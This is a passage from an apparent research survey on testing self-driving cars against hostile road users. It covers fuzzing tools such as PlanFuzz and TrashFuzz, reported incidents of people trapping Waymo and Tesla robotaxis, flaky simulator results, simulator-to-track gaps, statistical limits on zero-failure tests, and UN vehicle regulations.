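For security, the larger difficulty is that the attacker chooses what happens after the cut-in. If the driver in the example also brakes at 6 m/s² from the moment the drift becomes noticeable, the gap the model driver needs grows from 7.7 m to about 25 m. A hostile driver can therefore make many crashes unavoidable by the model's standard. Those crashes don't reveal a fault in the ego vehicle's software, but they are still successful attacks. A larger following distance or an earlier reaction to suspicious driving might prevent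 some of them.

The crashes a tester should count therefore depend on the purpose of the test. A developer looking for faults should keep the crashes that a careful driver would have avoided, whoever was legally to blame. A study of hostile drivers should also count unavoidable crashes that a real person could have caused, and report them separately. Most papers on these generators report a single collision rate that combines avoidable and unavoidable crashes.

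### Failures without a crash

Blame is easier to assign when the attacker doesn't want a crash. PlanFuzz, which Wan and colleagues presented in 2022, looks for ways to make a planner so cautious that the car stops or gives up a manoeuvre when it could safely continue. Security researchers call this denial of service, because the attacker prevents the system from doing its job. According to Kim and colleagues, PlanFuzz adds physical objects to a driving scene, monitors which parts of the planner's code run, and uses this information to choose the next scene. Unlike DriveFuzz, it therefore needs access to the code.

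The method first defines situations in which the added objects should make no difference, for example because they are off the road and leave the lane clear. If the car stops anyway, the planner is at fault by definition, and testers don't need to reconstruct who hit whom. Wan and colleagues found nine previously unknown weaknesses of this kind in the planners of Apollo and Autoware. They tested only the planners, so a complete car might respond differently because it also failed to detect an object or misjudged its position.

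Needless caution is hard to remove because it comes from the same safety margins that prevent crashes. A planner that keeps well clear of a parked bicycle will cope better if a child appears from behind it. If the developer shrinks the margin to defeat an attacker who leaves bicycles by the road, the car becomes less safe around all other parked bicycles. Collision rate, the usual metric, doesn't show this trade-off because it doesn't penalize a car for stopping needlessly.

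Generators built for other purposes have found similar failures. DriveFuzz found that Behavior Agent stops indefinitely if another vehicle is standing on the pavement, and that it treats a stop sign as a red light and waits for it to turn green. In four of DynNPC's 20 patterns for Apollo, the car gets stuck, in one case behind a slow vehicle it had room to overtake. An attacker would need very little skill to drive slowly, and people have already obstructed driverless cars on public roads by simple means.

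TrashFuzz extends the idea from making the ego vehicle stop to making it break traffic laws. It searches for arrangements of ordinary roadside objects that cause such violations, with each object placed where it may lawfully stand. The objects do not move and carry no computed patterns. In simulation, these arrangements led Apollo to break 15 of the 24 traffic laws tested.

That figure counts kinds of offence, so it doesn't measure how often an arrangement works or how serious the result is. Crossing a line on an empty road and running a red light each add one law to the total. Fault is much clearer than in a cut-in, because a lawfully placed object doesn't excuse an offence. It is less clear that anyone is attacking. If the objects could have ended up there by chance, the arrangement is a test of ordinary safety, which the car would fail even without an attacker.

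## Reports of people obstructing driverless cars

People have stopped driverless cars on public roads with traffic cones, with their own vehicles and by standing in the way. In most reported cases, the car seems to have recognised the obstacle correctly and stopped as its developers intended. The evidence comes from news stories, police reports and passengers' accounts, so it is far less systematic than an experiment, but it covers commercial robotaxis, which outside researchers have hardly been able to test.

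### Cones and eggs

Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026. By late November it had counted at least 30 egg attacks on its cars there, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), which quotes a news report. A company investigator reported seven of these to the police, who filed a report linking them to one man. He stopped his Toyota Corolla in front of the Waymos, put orange cones around them so they couldn't leave, and threw eggs, sometimes from inside his car.

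Tangermann (2026) writes in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the cars are programmed not to enter areas marked by cones, which is sensible near roadworks. The published accounts don't show how much the cones helped to trap the cars, since the Corolla was already in the way.

Waymo took the cars out of service for cleaning, which cost about $2,000 in total, or about $67 for each of the 30 incidents, not counting lost fares.

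Nobody has publicly identified the man, and his motive is unknown. His car is registered to a fleet that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing company. Tangermann suggests that he may resent competition from driverless cars, but the registration is weak evidence for that.

Protesters in San Francisco used cones to stop robotaxis in 2023. Safe Street Rebel, a group opposed to the expansion of Waymo and its then rival Cruise, posted a video showing that a cone on the bonnet disabled a robotaxi (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The cone may block a camera's view, and a car with a blocked view should stop. A human driver would stop too, but would then get out and remove the cone. Waymo's software has changed since 2023, and Cruise no longer runs robotaxis.

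### Jumping in front of a Cybercab

In September 2026, a video showed a man hiding behind a pole and jumping into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without pedals or a steering wheel. He then ran alongside the car and crossed in front of it again, and appeared to make two more attempts, though he stayed off the road in the last one. The Cybercab stopped every time, according to Carscoops' *PSA*. A Jeep got stuck behind it and changed lanes to pass. *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* (Herger, 2026), a blog post, says the footage came from Austin, Texas, and mentions earlier videos of people doing the same to Cruise's cars.

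The Cybercab avoided a collision each time, but the clip is weak evidence that it always would. At 25 mph, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 10 m to stop, even if it reacts instantly. Someone who jumps out at half that distance will be hit unless the car can steer around them. Neither account includes the Cybercab's speed or its distance from the man, so his timing may have done as much as the software to prevent a collision. The driver behind also had to react to a sudden stop they had no reason to expect.

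### Passengers in stopped cars

A robotaxi that stops for a hostile person may be carrying passengers. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the three people inside for giving money to a robot. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, relies on the account of one passenger, Doug Fulop, which a police report supports.

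The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo told the passengers that it would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man. He moved away from the car, and it drove off. The police arrived shortly afterwards.

Two men attacked a Waymo in San Francisco on 9 May while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. The car stayed where it was after one of them grabbed the bumper, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), a record based on a single newspaper article. The doors were locked, but the men climbed on the car and smashed its windows. Remote support declined Watson's request to move the car during the attack. He reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. Barmann (2026) adds in *Waymo Under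 Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson could not sound the horn during it.

A report of a robbery is much harder to confirm. *拦车抢劫还能这么干？* (智行汽车, 2026), a June 2026 post on a Chinese motoring blog, relays an internet user's story that robbers stopped a Waymo in San Francisco, broke both front windows and punched the passenger three times. Waymo reportedly offered five free rides as compensation. The blogger describes a video of the broken windows, but the rest depends on the passenger's account. No police statement or American news report seems to confirm it.

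Older cases were less violent. In 2024, two men stood in front of a car carrying Amina Green and harassed her. That year, a man also tried to cover a car's sensors while a couple was inside. The couple described the incident in ABC7 News' *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*. In Los Angeles, five men on electric bicycles surrounded a Waymo and demanded that the passenger open the car.

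| Place and date | What kept the car from leaving | Reported duration | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2024 | Two men in front of it | A few minutes | Passenger, with video |
| San Francisco, 2024 | A man covering its sensors | Minutes | Passengers |
| Los Angeles, May 2025 | Five men on bicycles | About 5 minutes | Passenger |
| San Francisco, January 2026 | A man close to the car | About 6 minutes | Passenger and police report |
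| San Francisco, May 2026 | A man holding the bumper | About 10 minutes | Passenger |

The published accounts describe how three of these incidents ended: the sensor covering, the Los Angeles case and the January attack. Each ended when the people outside the car left. Neither the support staff nor the police had freed the car.

### Why a collision count misses the problem

The attack in the shirt experiment depended on SimLingo detecting a stop sign that wasn't there. The people in these reports didn't need to cause a perception error, because there really was a person in front of the car or a cone beside it. Better perception would only have increased the system's confidence that the car should stay stopped.

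The Cybercab and all the other cars in the table would pass a test that counts only collisions. Adding a check for stopped cars may not catch these obstructions, because DriveFuzz and PlanFuzz count a stop as a failure only if it is needless, and the stop is justified when a man is holding the car's bumper.

Counting every long stop as a failure would also be wrong, because it would favor cars that push through crowds. A fairer test is whether a competent driver in the same position could have left without endangering anyone. The New York Times article assumes that a taxi driver would have driven away from Fulop's attacker. That may be true, but it depends on how much free space there was around the car, which the article doesn't describe. A tester could vary that space in simulation and record how long the car stays after a safe way out appears and how this affects traffic behind it. Staying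 for ten minutes is not a fault if people stand on every side of the car, but failing to use an empty lane behind it is one that developers can fix.

### Never hitting a person and never being trapped by one

Fulop thinks Waymo should intervene when a hostile person threatens its riders. He stopped using the service for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy. But to drive away from attackers, a car must first distinguish them from other people nearby, most of whom are crossing the road, waiting for a ride, drunk or curious.

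Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who block a car is an attacker, and that software correctly classifies 99% of attackers and 99% of everyone else. Among 1,000 such people, it would flag the one attacker and about ten others, so roughly ten out of eleven alarms would be false. If the car responded to an alarm by driving towards the person, it would endanger far more innocent people than it would rescue passengers. The numbers are invented, but the problem remains as long as attackers are a tiny minority.

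Strict caution also has a drawback, because people learn to rely on it. Someone who steps in front of a robotaxi can be fairly confident that it will stop and stay stopped for as long as they stand there, whereas a human driver might not see them or stay calm. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues made a similar point about drivers as attackers.

A car under attack can do more than wait or drive at someone. It could reverse slowly if the road behind is clear, or steer around the person, leaving plenty of room. A remote worker watching the cameras can also judge hostility better than software can, at least in a case as clear as a man smashing the windscreen. Waymo would not move Fulop's car while anyone was nearby, whatever that person was doing. This rule is easy to follow and prevents a remote worker from injuring someone by mistake, but it also lets an attacker decide when the car can leave.

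Some passengers prefer the cautious car even after an attack. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, the passenger in Los Angeles, said that a human driver might have panicked and escalated the situation, or made him hand over his wallet. Green felt "like a sitting duck" but still considered Waymo safer than a ride-hailing service, where some drivers had made her uncomfortable. Nobody broke a window in either case, so Watson's experience, in which he feared for his life, is a better test of the advice to stay inside.

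### What operators, police and prosecutors do

Waymo's first response is remote support. After the incident with Green, the company told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that its staff can talk to riders at any hour and coordinate with the police. After the man tried to cover the sensors on the couple's car, Waymo told them in an email that riders should stay inside when a pedestrian attacks the vehicle. This support may calm passengers and bring help sooner, but it doesn't free the car while the attacker stays close.

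The law is easier to apply when the attacker leaves visible damage. In August 2025, the San Francisco District Attorney announced charges against a man accused of damaging several Waymos in the city. He allegedly stomped on one car's windscreen until it caved in while a passenger was inside. Barmann reports that he was charged with felony vandalism after four documented incidents.

*Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf, 3 December 2026) reports that prosecutors declined to charge the man throwing the eggs because they saw no damage and therefore no crime, while Waymo disagrees and points to the cleaning bill and the time its cars spent out of service. The district attorney's office is still collecting evidence and plans to work with the city attorney on a legal way to make him stop. For a test of the driving system, his ability to hold a car in place matters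 more than the egg on the paintwork, but the prosecutors' published explanation doesn't mention it.

Access to video also affects what the police can do. They have pictures of the man in Denver and his car. After the attack on Watson, however, Waymo refused to give him its recording, saying he had shown no proper legal justification for the request. The police classified the case as malicious mischief and, according to Barmann, could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges. A passenger may therefore depend on the operator for the best evidence of an attack, even when the passenger is also complaining about how the operator responded.

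Waymo has also sued alleged vandals, according to earlier coverage in Futurism, which published Tangermann's article. A lawsuit may deter someone who repeatedly targets the cars, if the company can identify them, but it is less likely to deter someone who suddenly loses their temper.

### Mass bookings

An attacker can also obstruct robotaxis without going near one. *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) reports that Riley Walz got 50 people to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at the same time. The cars backed up, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning.

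Hong calls this a denial-of-service attack. Each booking was ordinary, and each car did what a customer had asked. The weakness was in the dispatch system, which sent too many cars to a street with one way out. Simulating a single ego vehicle could not reveal this weakness, however realistic the traffic. Limiting how many cars go to one street would make the prank harder, but could also inconvenience customers leaving a concert.

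Robotaxis have also blocked streets when nobody was attacking them. San Francisco's mayor wrote that Waymos got stuck in traffic lanes after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 and brought traffic to a standstill. During a power cut in December 2025, they caused gridlock at junctions where the traffic lights were out. An operator that learns to clear such jams quickly would also be better prepared for a prank.

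### No confirmed pattern or planned manoeuvre

None of these reports describes anyone using a computed pattern against a deployed robotaxi, or a planned driving manoeuvre like those Acero searches for, in which the attacker tries to make the car hit something else. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. If a printed pattern made a car brake for no apparent reason, passengers might think it was a software fault, and only the company would have the data to find the cause.

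The closest cases are older ones from Arizona, where Waymo's test vehicles had human backup drivers. In June 2018, a man in a PT Cruiser harassed two Waymos in Chandler. He made faces and gestures at one, struggled to stay in his lane and then swerved into another "without regard for other traffic", according to a police report quoted by Phoenix New Times. In the same period, a Jeep driver deliberately forced Waymo's vans off the road, according to *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (The Truth About Cars, 2021). Neither account suggests that the drivers had worked out how the software would respond. The man in Denver also used his car, but he only had to stop it in front of a Waymo.

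### How often it happens

News reports don't provide enough information to calculate how often these incidents happen. Waymo called such situations "exceedingly rare" in 2024, when it was providing about 100,000 rides a week, but KQED's report doesn't include the number of incidents. Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025. If a passenger faced a serious attack once in every million trips, there would be 15 attacks a year at that volume, enough for a steady supply of alarming stories even though any one rider would be very unlikely to be attacked.

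Even the Denver figures don't yield a useful rate. Waymo's whole fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, but Stumpf gives no separate figure for Denver, and one man may be responsible for all 30 incidents. The police report covered only seven of them, so a count based on police records would have missed the other 23.

Incidents on video are also more likely to become news. The Cybercab case spread through a clip on social media. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes a passenger's video of a man waving a knife outside a car stopped at a traffic light, and calls it the latest in a string of viral incidents. Someone who blocks an empty robotaxi for two minutes on a quiet street will probably never appear in the news, although the car's cameras may record them. Operators could publish the number of deliberate obstructions per million miles, with the length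 of each stop and whether anyone was inside. To judge whether riders are safer without a driver, researchers would also need comparable figures for taxis, whose drivers and passengers can be attacked too.

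## Studies of the tests themselves

Most of the attack and failure rates above come from simulations. Anyone relying on them assumes that repeating a test would give much the same result, whether in the same simulator, in another one or on a real road. Several groups have repeated tests to check this, and the results often differ.

### Identical runs with different verdicts

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others when nothing has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for flaky tests in five combinations of simulator and driving program. They generated 1,000 random tests for each combination, except for Transfuser, which got 100 because each run took about 12 minutes. They ran every test ten times.

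Each verdict depended on a measurement. For example, the ego vehicle's smallest distance from another vehicle had to be above a threshold. The table gives the share of tests whose verdict changed at least once in the ten runs.

| Simulator and driving program | Staying in lane | Distance from other vehicles | Distance from pavements and fixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% |
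| CARLA, Pylot (a modular stack) | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (an end-to-end model) | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty road | 0.9% | – | – |

The low percentages for Pylot are weak reassurance, because most random tests are uneventful and pass every time. Of Pylot's 1,000 tests, 66 ended in a collision or near-contact with another vehicle in at least one of ten runs, and 64 passed in some runs and failed in others. If both counts refer to the same tests, only two failed in all ten runs. A search that ran each test once found 19 failures instead of 66.

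The paper's comparison for CARLA's built-in driver is less clear. The search with ten runs per test found 645 failures of this kind, and the search with one run per test found none. If 645 tests fail at least once in ten runs, running each once should produce about 64 failures or more. Flakiness alone can't explain zero failures, so the two searches probably differed in some other way.

Amini and colleagues also watched videos of 40 flaky tests to see what had varied. In one, the street vanished from under the car, which is clearly a simulator error. In 11, a vehicle lost control in ways that its controller should have prevented, for example by spinning on the spot. In the other 28, the driving was plausible but differed slightly between runs. For example, a car hit another vehicle in some runs and just missed it in others. The researchers recommend discarding only the physically impossible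 runs.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin tested newer software, CARLA 0.9.15 with TransFuser++, a successor to Transfuser. They ran 220 short benchmark scenarios ten times each, and the results varied in 96 of them (43.6%). Their definition of flaky is broader, since it includes scenarios where the car collides once in some runs and twice in others, even though it fails in every run. It also includes differences in whether the car drives too slowly, which varied more than anything else.

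Collisions with other vehicles varied the second most. Some of that variation may come from a known fault in how this version of CARLA detects collisions. Collisions with pedestrians hardly varied, but that may be only because there were few of them.

One of the flakiest scenarios, a cut-in on a three-lane motorway much like one a hostile driver might attempt, had six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, the other car pulled ahead before cutting in and caused a severe collision that ended the ego vehicle's journey. In another, it was still behind when it moved over, and the ego vehicle recovered from a milder impact. The other car therefore behaved slightly differently each time, even though the script was the same. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, repeated runs diverged within the first three sensor readings.

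In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. Osikowicz and colleagues used a different driving program and different scenarios there, so the two results don't allow a fair comparison of the simulators. The MetaDrive result does show that highly repeatable simulation is possible. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes significant variation in commonly used simulators and indicates that such repeatability is not yet the norm.

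The driving software can also make results vary between runs. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DeFT* that Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input. But Apollo's modules run in parallel in real time, and a message that arrives slightly late changes the planner's input. In one scenario, Apollo avoided a collision in 16 of 20 simulations. In others, it turned left from a lane meant for going straight and cut off a waiting car. Of 6,158 scenarios from eight test generators, 187 had a collision in some runs but not in others.

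### Attacks that work some of the time

Real traffic varies too, so an attack that succeeds in four of 20 runs is still a weakness. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes discarding the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky, meaning their results changed between runs, before building a dataset. That is reasonable for training a program on clean examples, but a security tester who did the same would discard some of the attacks.

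Running each test once misses many attacks that succeed only some of the time. If an attack works one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, and ten independent runs have an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of all missing it. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 14 runs.

The opposite mistake in a search is to treat a lucky success as a dependable attack. If a program tries 1,000 manoeuvres that each have a 1% chance of causing a crash, it will report about ten successful attacks, each of which will fail in about 99 of 100 replays. Luck may explain some of Acero's failed replays, since its researchers did not replay the attacks unchanged to rule this out.

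*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA tends to run slower than real time, so a tester has to choose between running more scenarios and repeating each one more times. Amini and colleagues trained programs to predict from one run whether a test's measurements would vary noticeably if the test were repeated. On a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 100% is perfect, these programs scored between 82% and 96% in three of the five setups. With such a program, a tester could repeat only the tests predicted to vary, though the program would probably need retraining for each new driving system.

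Huai and colleagues record the messages that Apollo's modules exchange during a simulation and replay them to the planner alone, so that it makes the same decision every time. These replays detected all 658 collision failures found in the full simulations and cut the time to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%.

This helps a developer find the faulty decision behind an attack, but it can't confirm that a repair has stopped the attack, because the recorded attacker can't respond to the repaired planner.

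### The same test in two simulators

Repeating a test in the same simulator doesn't expose an error that the simulator makes every time, so Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) moved tests between two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*. They tested a driver-assistance function that warns of pedestrians but never brakes. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, direction and speed to find cases in which the two came within a metre of each other or the time to collision fell to half a second.

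The search produced 400 such scenarios in each simulator. The function failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones. The totals are similar, but failures in one simulator often did not occur in the other.

| Where the search found the failures | Number found | Still failures in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

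Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. In the other 45, they still came close, but the function detected the pedestrian. Most of the disagreement therefore came from how the car and the pedestrian moved rather than how they looked to a sensor, even though the researchers had reduced the scene to a straight road and one pedestrian.

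Such differences especially affect tests with a scripted attacker, because a step into the road timed for one simulator's car may come too early or too late for another's. Broader findings were more consistent between the simulators. In both, the function failed in every generated scenario where the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running several simulators and searching for failures on which they agree, since these are less likely to be artefacts. In Borg and colleagues' data, that rule would have removed about two-thirds of the PreScan failures. A developer with little time might accept this, but for a security test the rejected failures are still worth checking on a track, because nobody knows which simulator's result was correct.

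### From the simulator to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did that kind of check in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, a test track in California and a digital copy of the track in the LGSVL simulator. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated in the road and then walked on. On the track, the pedestrian was a soft dummy pulled by a motorised platform. The researchers called a run unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so a pedestrian directly in front of the car would be almost touching it at that distance.

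The researchers simulated 1,294 versions, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they waited. About 2% were unsafe. The researchers then picked seven versions and ran them 23 times on the track.

| Result in simulation | Versions | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
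| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The car hit the dummy in one of the unsafe runs. The simulator had some predictive value. If its predictions were unrelated to the track results, a split this uneven between the first row and the other two would occur less than 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.009, Fisher's exact test). That calculation treats all 23 runs as independent, although several repeated the same version.

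The simulator was much worse at predicting individual runs. In one version, the closest approach ranged from about 3 m to 14 m over five runs. In another, the simulated car stayed 5.85 m away, but the real one came within 1.94 m on its first run.

Some of this variation came from the testers' timing. The platform couldn't start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone pressed a button when a countdown ended. A human attacker would make similar timing errors, and five of the eight runs were unsafe despite them. Hesitating this way takes no unusual skill, so the results are relevant to security even though the researchers were studying ordinary safety.

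Judging from Apollo's logs, planning probably caused four of the six unsafe runs, as the software switched back and forth between giving way and going first. In one run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision came after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The software dates from January 2019, and nobody has reported repeating the seven tests with a current version.

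Track tests are slow as well as expensive. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up the scenario, and another half day for around 25 runs. VP-AutoTest makes such tests less dangerous by mixing real cars with simulated traffic, but it still needs a track and a vehicle.

A cheaper option is to compare a small robot with a simulation of it. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) did this with Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale model car that has its own simulator and software that steers it along a lane. This setup can test whether lane-keeping errors carry over from simulation to real driving, but not whether attacks by other drivers do, because lane keeping involves no response to traffic.

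### What a result of zero allows

When an attack fails in every run, its true success rate may still be well above zero. If the rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often take the highest rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time as the upper limit at 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

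*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs without a success | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3 divided by *n* is a good approximation. The five clearly safe runs on Fremont and colleagues' track are compatible with an unsafe outcome in almost half of all runs. In the shirt experiment, the car never stopped in some conditions, but each of these had only ten runs, so the true stopping rate in each could have been as high as 26%.

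In the stop-sign experiment by Wang, Luo and colleagues, the older attacks failed in all ten runs at each of 15 combinations of attack, detector and speed. Pooling all 150 runs gives an upper limit of 2% on the average success rate, which is lower than the limit from ten runs alone. But a single combination could still have a success rate of 20%, and an attacker would choose that one.

More runs lower the limit only if each adds information. In a perfectly repeatable simulator, 300 identical runs give no more information than one. In a flaky simulator, they will differ, but perhaps only because the computer finished its calculations in a different order. Runs are more useful if they vary what would vary on a road, such as the speeds, the gap between the cars and the attacker's timing. At 12 minutes a run, as with Transfuser, 300 runs take 60 hours on one computer and 3,000 take 25 days.

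### Coverage when the attacker chooses the case

Safety testers face a similar problem with rare crashes. According to Zhong and colleagues, a self-driving system would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that it is 20% safer than an average human driver. Weighted scenario tests, like those of Feng, Sun and colleagues, can estimate a crash rate with far less driving. Omitting a situation from the tests barely affects the estimate if the situation is rare and not unusually deadly.

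The rarity of a failure does not protect a car from an attacker, who can deliberately repeat the movements that cause it. In Fremont and colleagues' simulations, about 2% of runs were unsafe when the pedestrian's movements were chosen at random. On the track, five of eight runs were unsafe when a dummy repeated two of the unsafe movements. Both tests used the same car at the same junction. The lower rate is relevant to hesitant pedestrians in general, and the higher rate is relevant to an attacker who already knows which hesitation works.

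Finding every failure by random testing quickly becomes impractical as failures depend on more conditions. Suppose a failure occurs only when each of three quantities, such as a speed, a gap and a delay, falls within a particular tenth of its range. One scenario in 1,000 meets those conditions, and about 3,000 random tests would have a 95% chance of hitting one. With six such quantities, the proportion falls to one in a million, and the same chance requires about three million tests. At a minute and a half each, they would keep one computer busy for more than eight years.

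The attacker faces the same enormous number of possibilities but needs only one that works, while the defender has to rule out all of them. Guided searches such as Acero's help both sides, but a search that finds nothing shows the tester only that this search found no attack in the computing time it had. The limits in the table above don't apply either, because they hold only if future runs resemble the tested ones, and an attacker will try to make them different.

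By contrast, a single successful attack is enough to disprove a claim that no attack exists, provided the attack is real. The test in which the street disappeared from under the car disproves nothing about the driving software, and neither does a collision that occurs only in the PreScan simulator.

### Narrower claims that tests can support

These objections are strongest against the claim that a vehicle is secure against every attacker. A tester can instead claim security under a specific threat model, such as an attacker who has one car, no copy of the software and a single attempt, and who obeys the speed limit. This leaves far fewer cases to search, lets readers judge whether the limits are realistic, and allows another group to test the same claim with a better search.

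A formal proof goes further than testing because it covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test. Zhong and colleagues describe Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules for verifying that a planner will never cause an accident for which the ego vehicle is responsible. An attacker could exploit two gaps in it. The proof covers the planner but not the neural networks that locate surrounding objects, and these networks are notoriously hard to verify. It also excludes accidents that are someone else's fault, which a hostile driver may be willing to cause. As of 2021, Zhong and colleagues knew of no formal method that verified a complete driving system.

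In principle, a proof about a simulated car applies to the real car if the real car's path never strays from the simulated path by more than a known amount, and the simulated car keeps a larger margin than that. Fremont and colleagues measured the worst deviation in position and timing, and found values of about 5 to 11, in metres or seconds. Their clearly safe scenarios had a simulated margin of only 3 to 3.5 m. They conclude that the simulation was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

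A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested, so a developer can keep every known attack and run it again after each update. Flaky tests complicate this. If an attack used to work one time in five, ten runs after an update will all fail 11% of the time, even if the update changed nothing. The developer also needs to search for new attacks, since an update can introduce a weakness that no stored attack exploits.

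### Open research software and closed commercial systems

Outsiders can do most of this work only on open software. Huai and colleagues could trace a collision to a late message only because outsiders can record the messages between Apollo's modules, which nobody outside Waymo can do with that company's cars.

The open versions are often old by the time results appear. Fremont and colleagues used Apollo 3.5 because it was the newest version their hardware supported. The 2026 version of the DynNPC paper by Lu and colleagues still reports tests of Apollo 8.0 in a 2021 release of LGSVL. Apollo is a more realistic target than most research software, since Baidu runs a robotaxi service in Wuhan with a commercial version. But the open and commercial versions may have different faults.

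Companies run far more tests than any university could. Zhong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Waymo had reported more than 15 billion miles in its own simulator. Outsiders can't learn from total mileage how many of those miles involved a hostile road user, how often identical runs gave different results or how well the simulator predicts what happens on a track. Operators could publish all three without revealing a usable attack. An independent laboratory with access to the real software could also run its own searches for attacks.

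### What the regulations require

UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each type of vehicle and test whether its protective measures work. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Its annex of threats includes false messages, corrupted software updates and tampering with sensors. A driver who brakes sharply in front of a robotaxi does none of these things. A false road sign is harder to classify, because it misleads the camera without interfering with any component. A manufacturer may include both in its risk assessment, but the regulation prescribes no driving test with a hostile road user.

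The UN rules on automated driving treat other road users as a safety matter. Regulation No. 157 requires that the system not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its tests include cars that cut in, which can look exactly like an attack, but they compare the system with a careful human driver in ordinary traffic. Even that standard is not settled. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* applied three reference models to the same generated crashes. The models classified between 79.7% and 97.1% of the crashes as avoidable, and their results all agreed for only 73.8%.

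The UN's broader guidelines for assessing automated driving combine a catalogue of scenarios with simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit and monitoring of vehicles in use. All of these methods could include a hostile actor, but none requires one. ISO 34502, a voluntary international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, explicitly excludes cybersecurity and misuse.

None of these documents appears to require a test in which another road user is trying to make the vehicle fail. Such a test is outside both the safety rules, which cover foreseeable traffic, and the security rules, which cover electronics. A manufacturer could voluntarily list hostile drivers and pedestrians in its cybersecurity risk assessment and test the vehicle against them with the scenario methods it already uses for safety.

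*Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) says that validation of driver-assistance systems under global regulations still relies mainly on physical vehicle tests, which are slow and costly. This would limit what the tests could show about attacks. If a regulator added a hostile cut-in and a car passed all ten runs, the same cut-in could still succeed about a quarter of the time.
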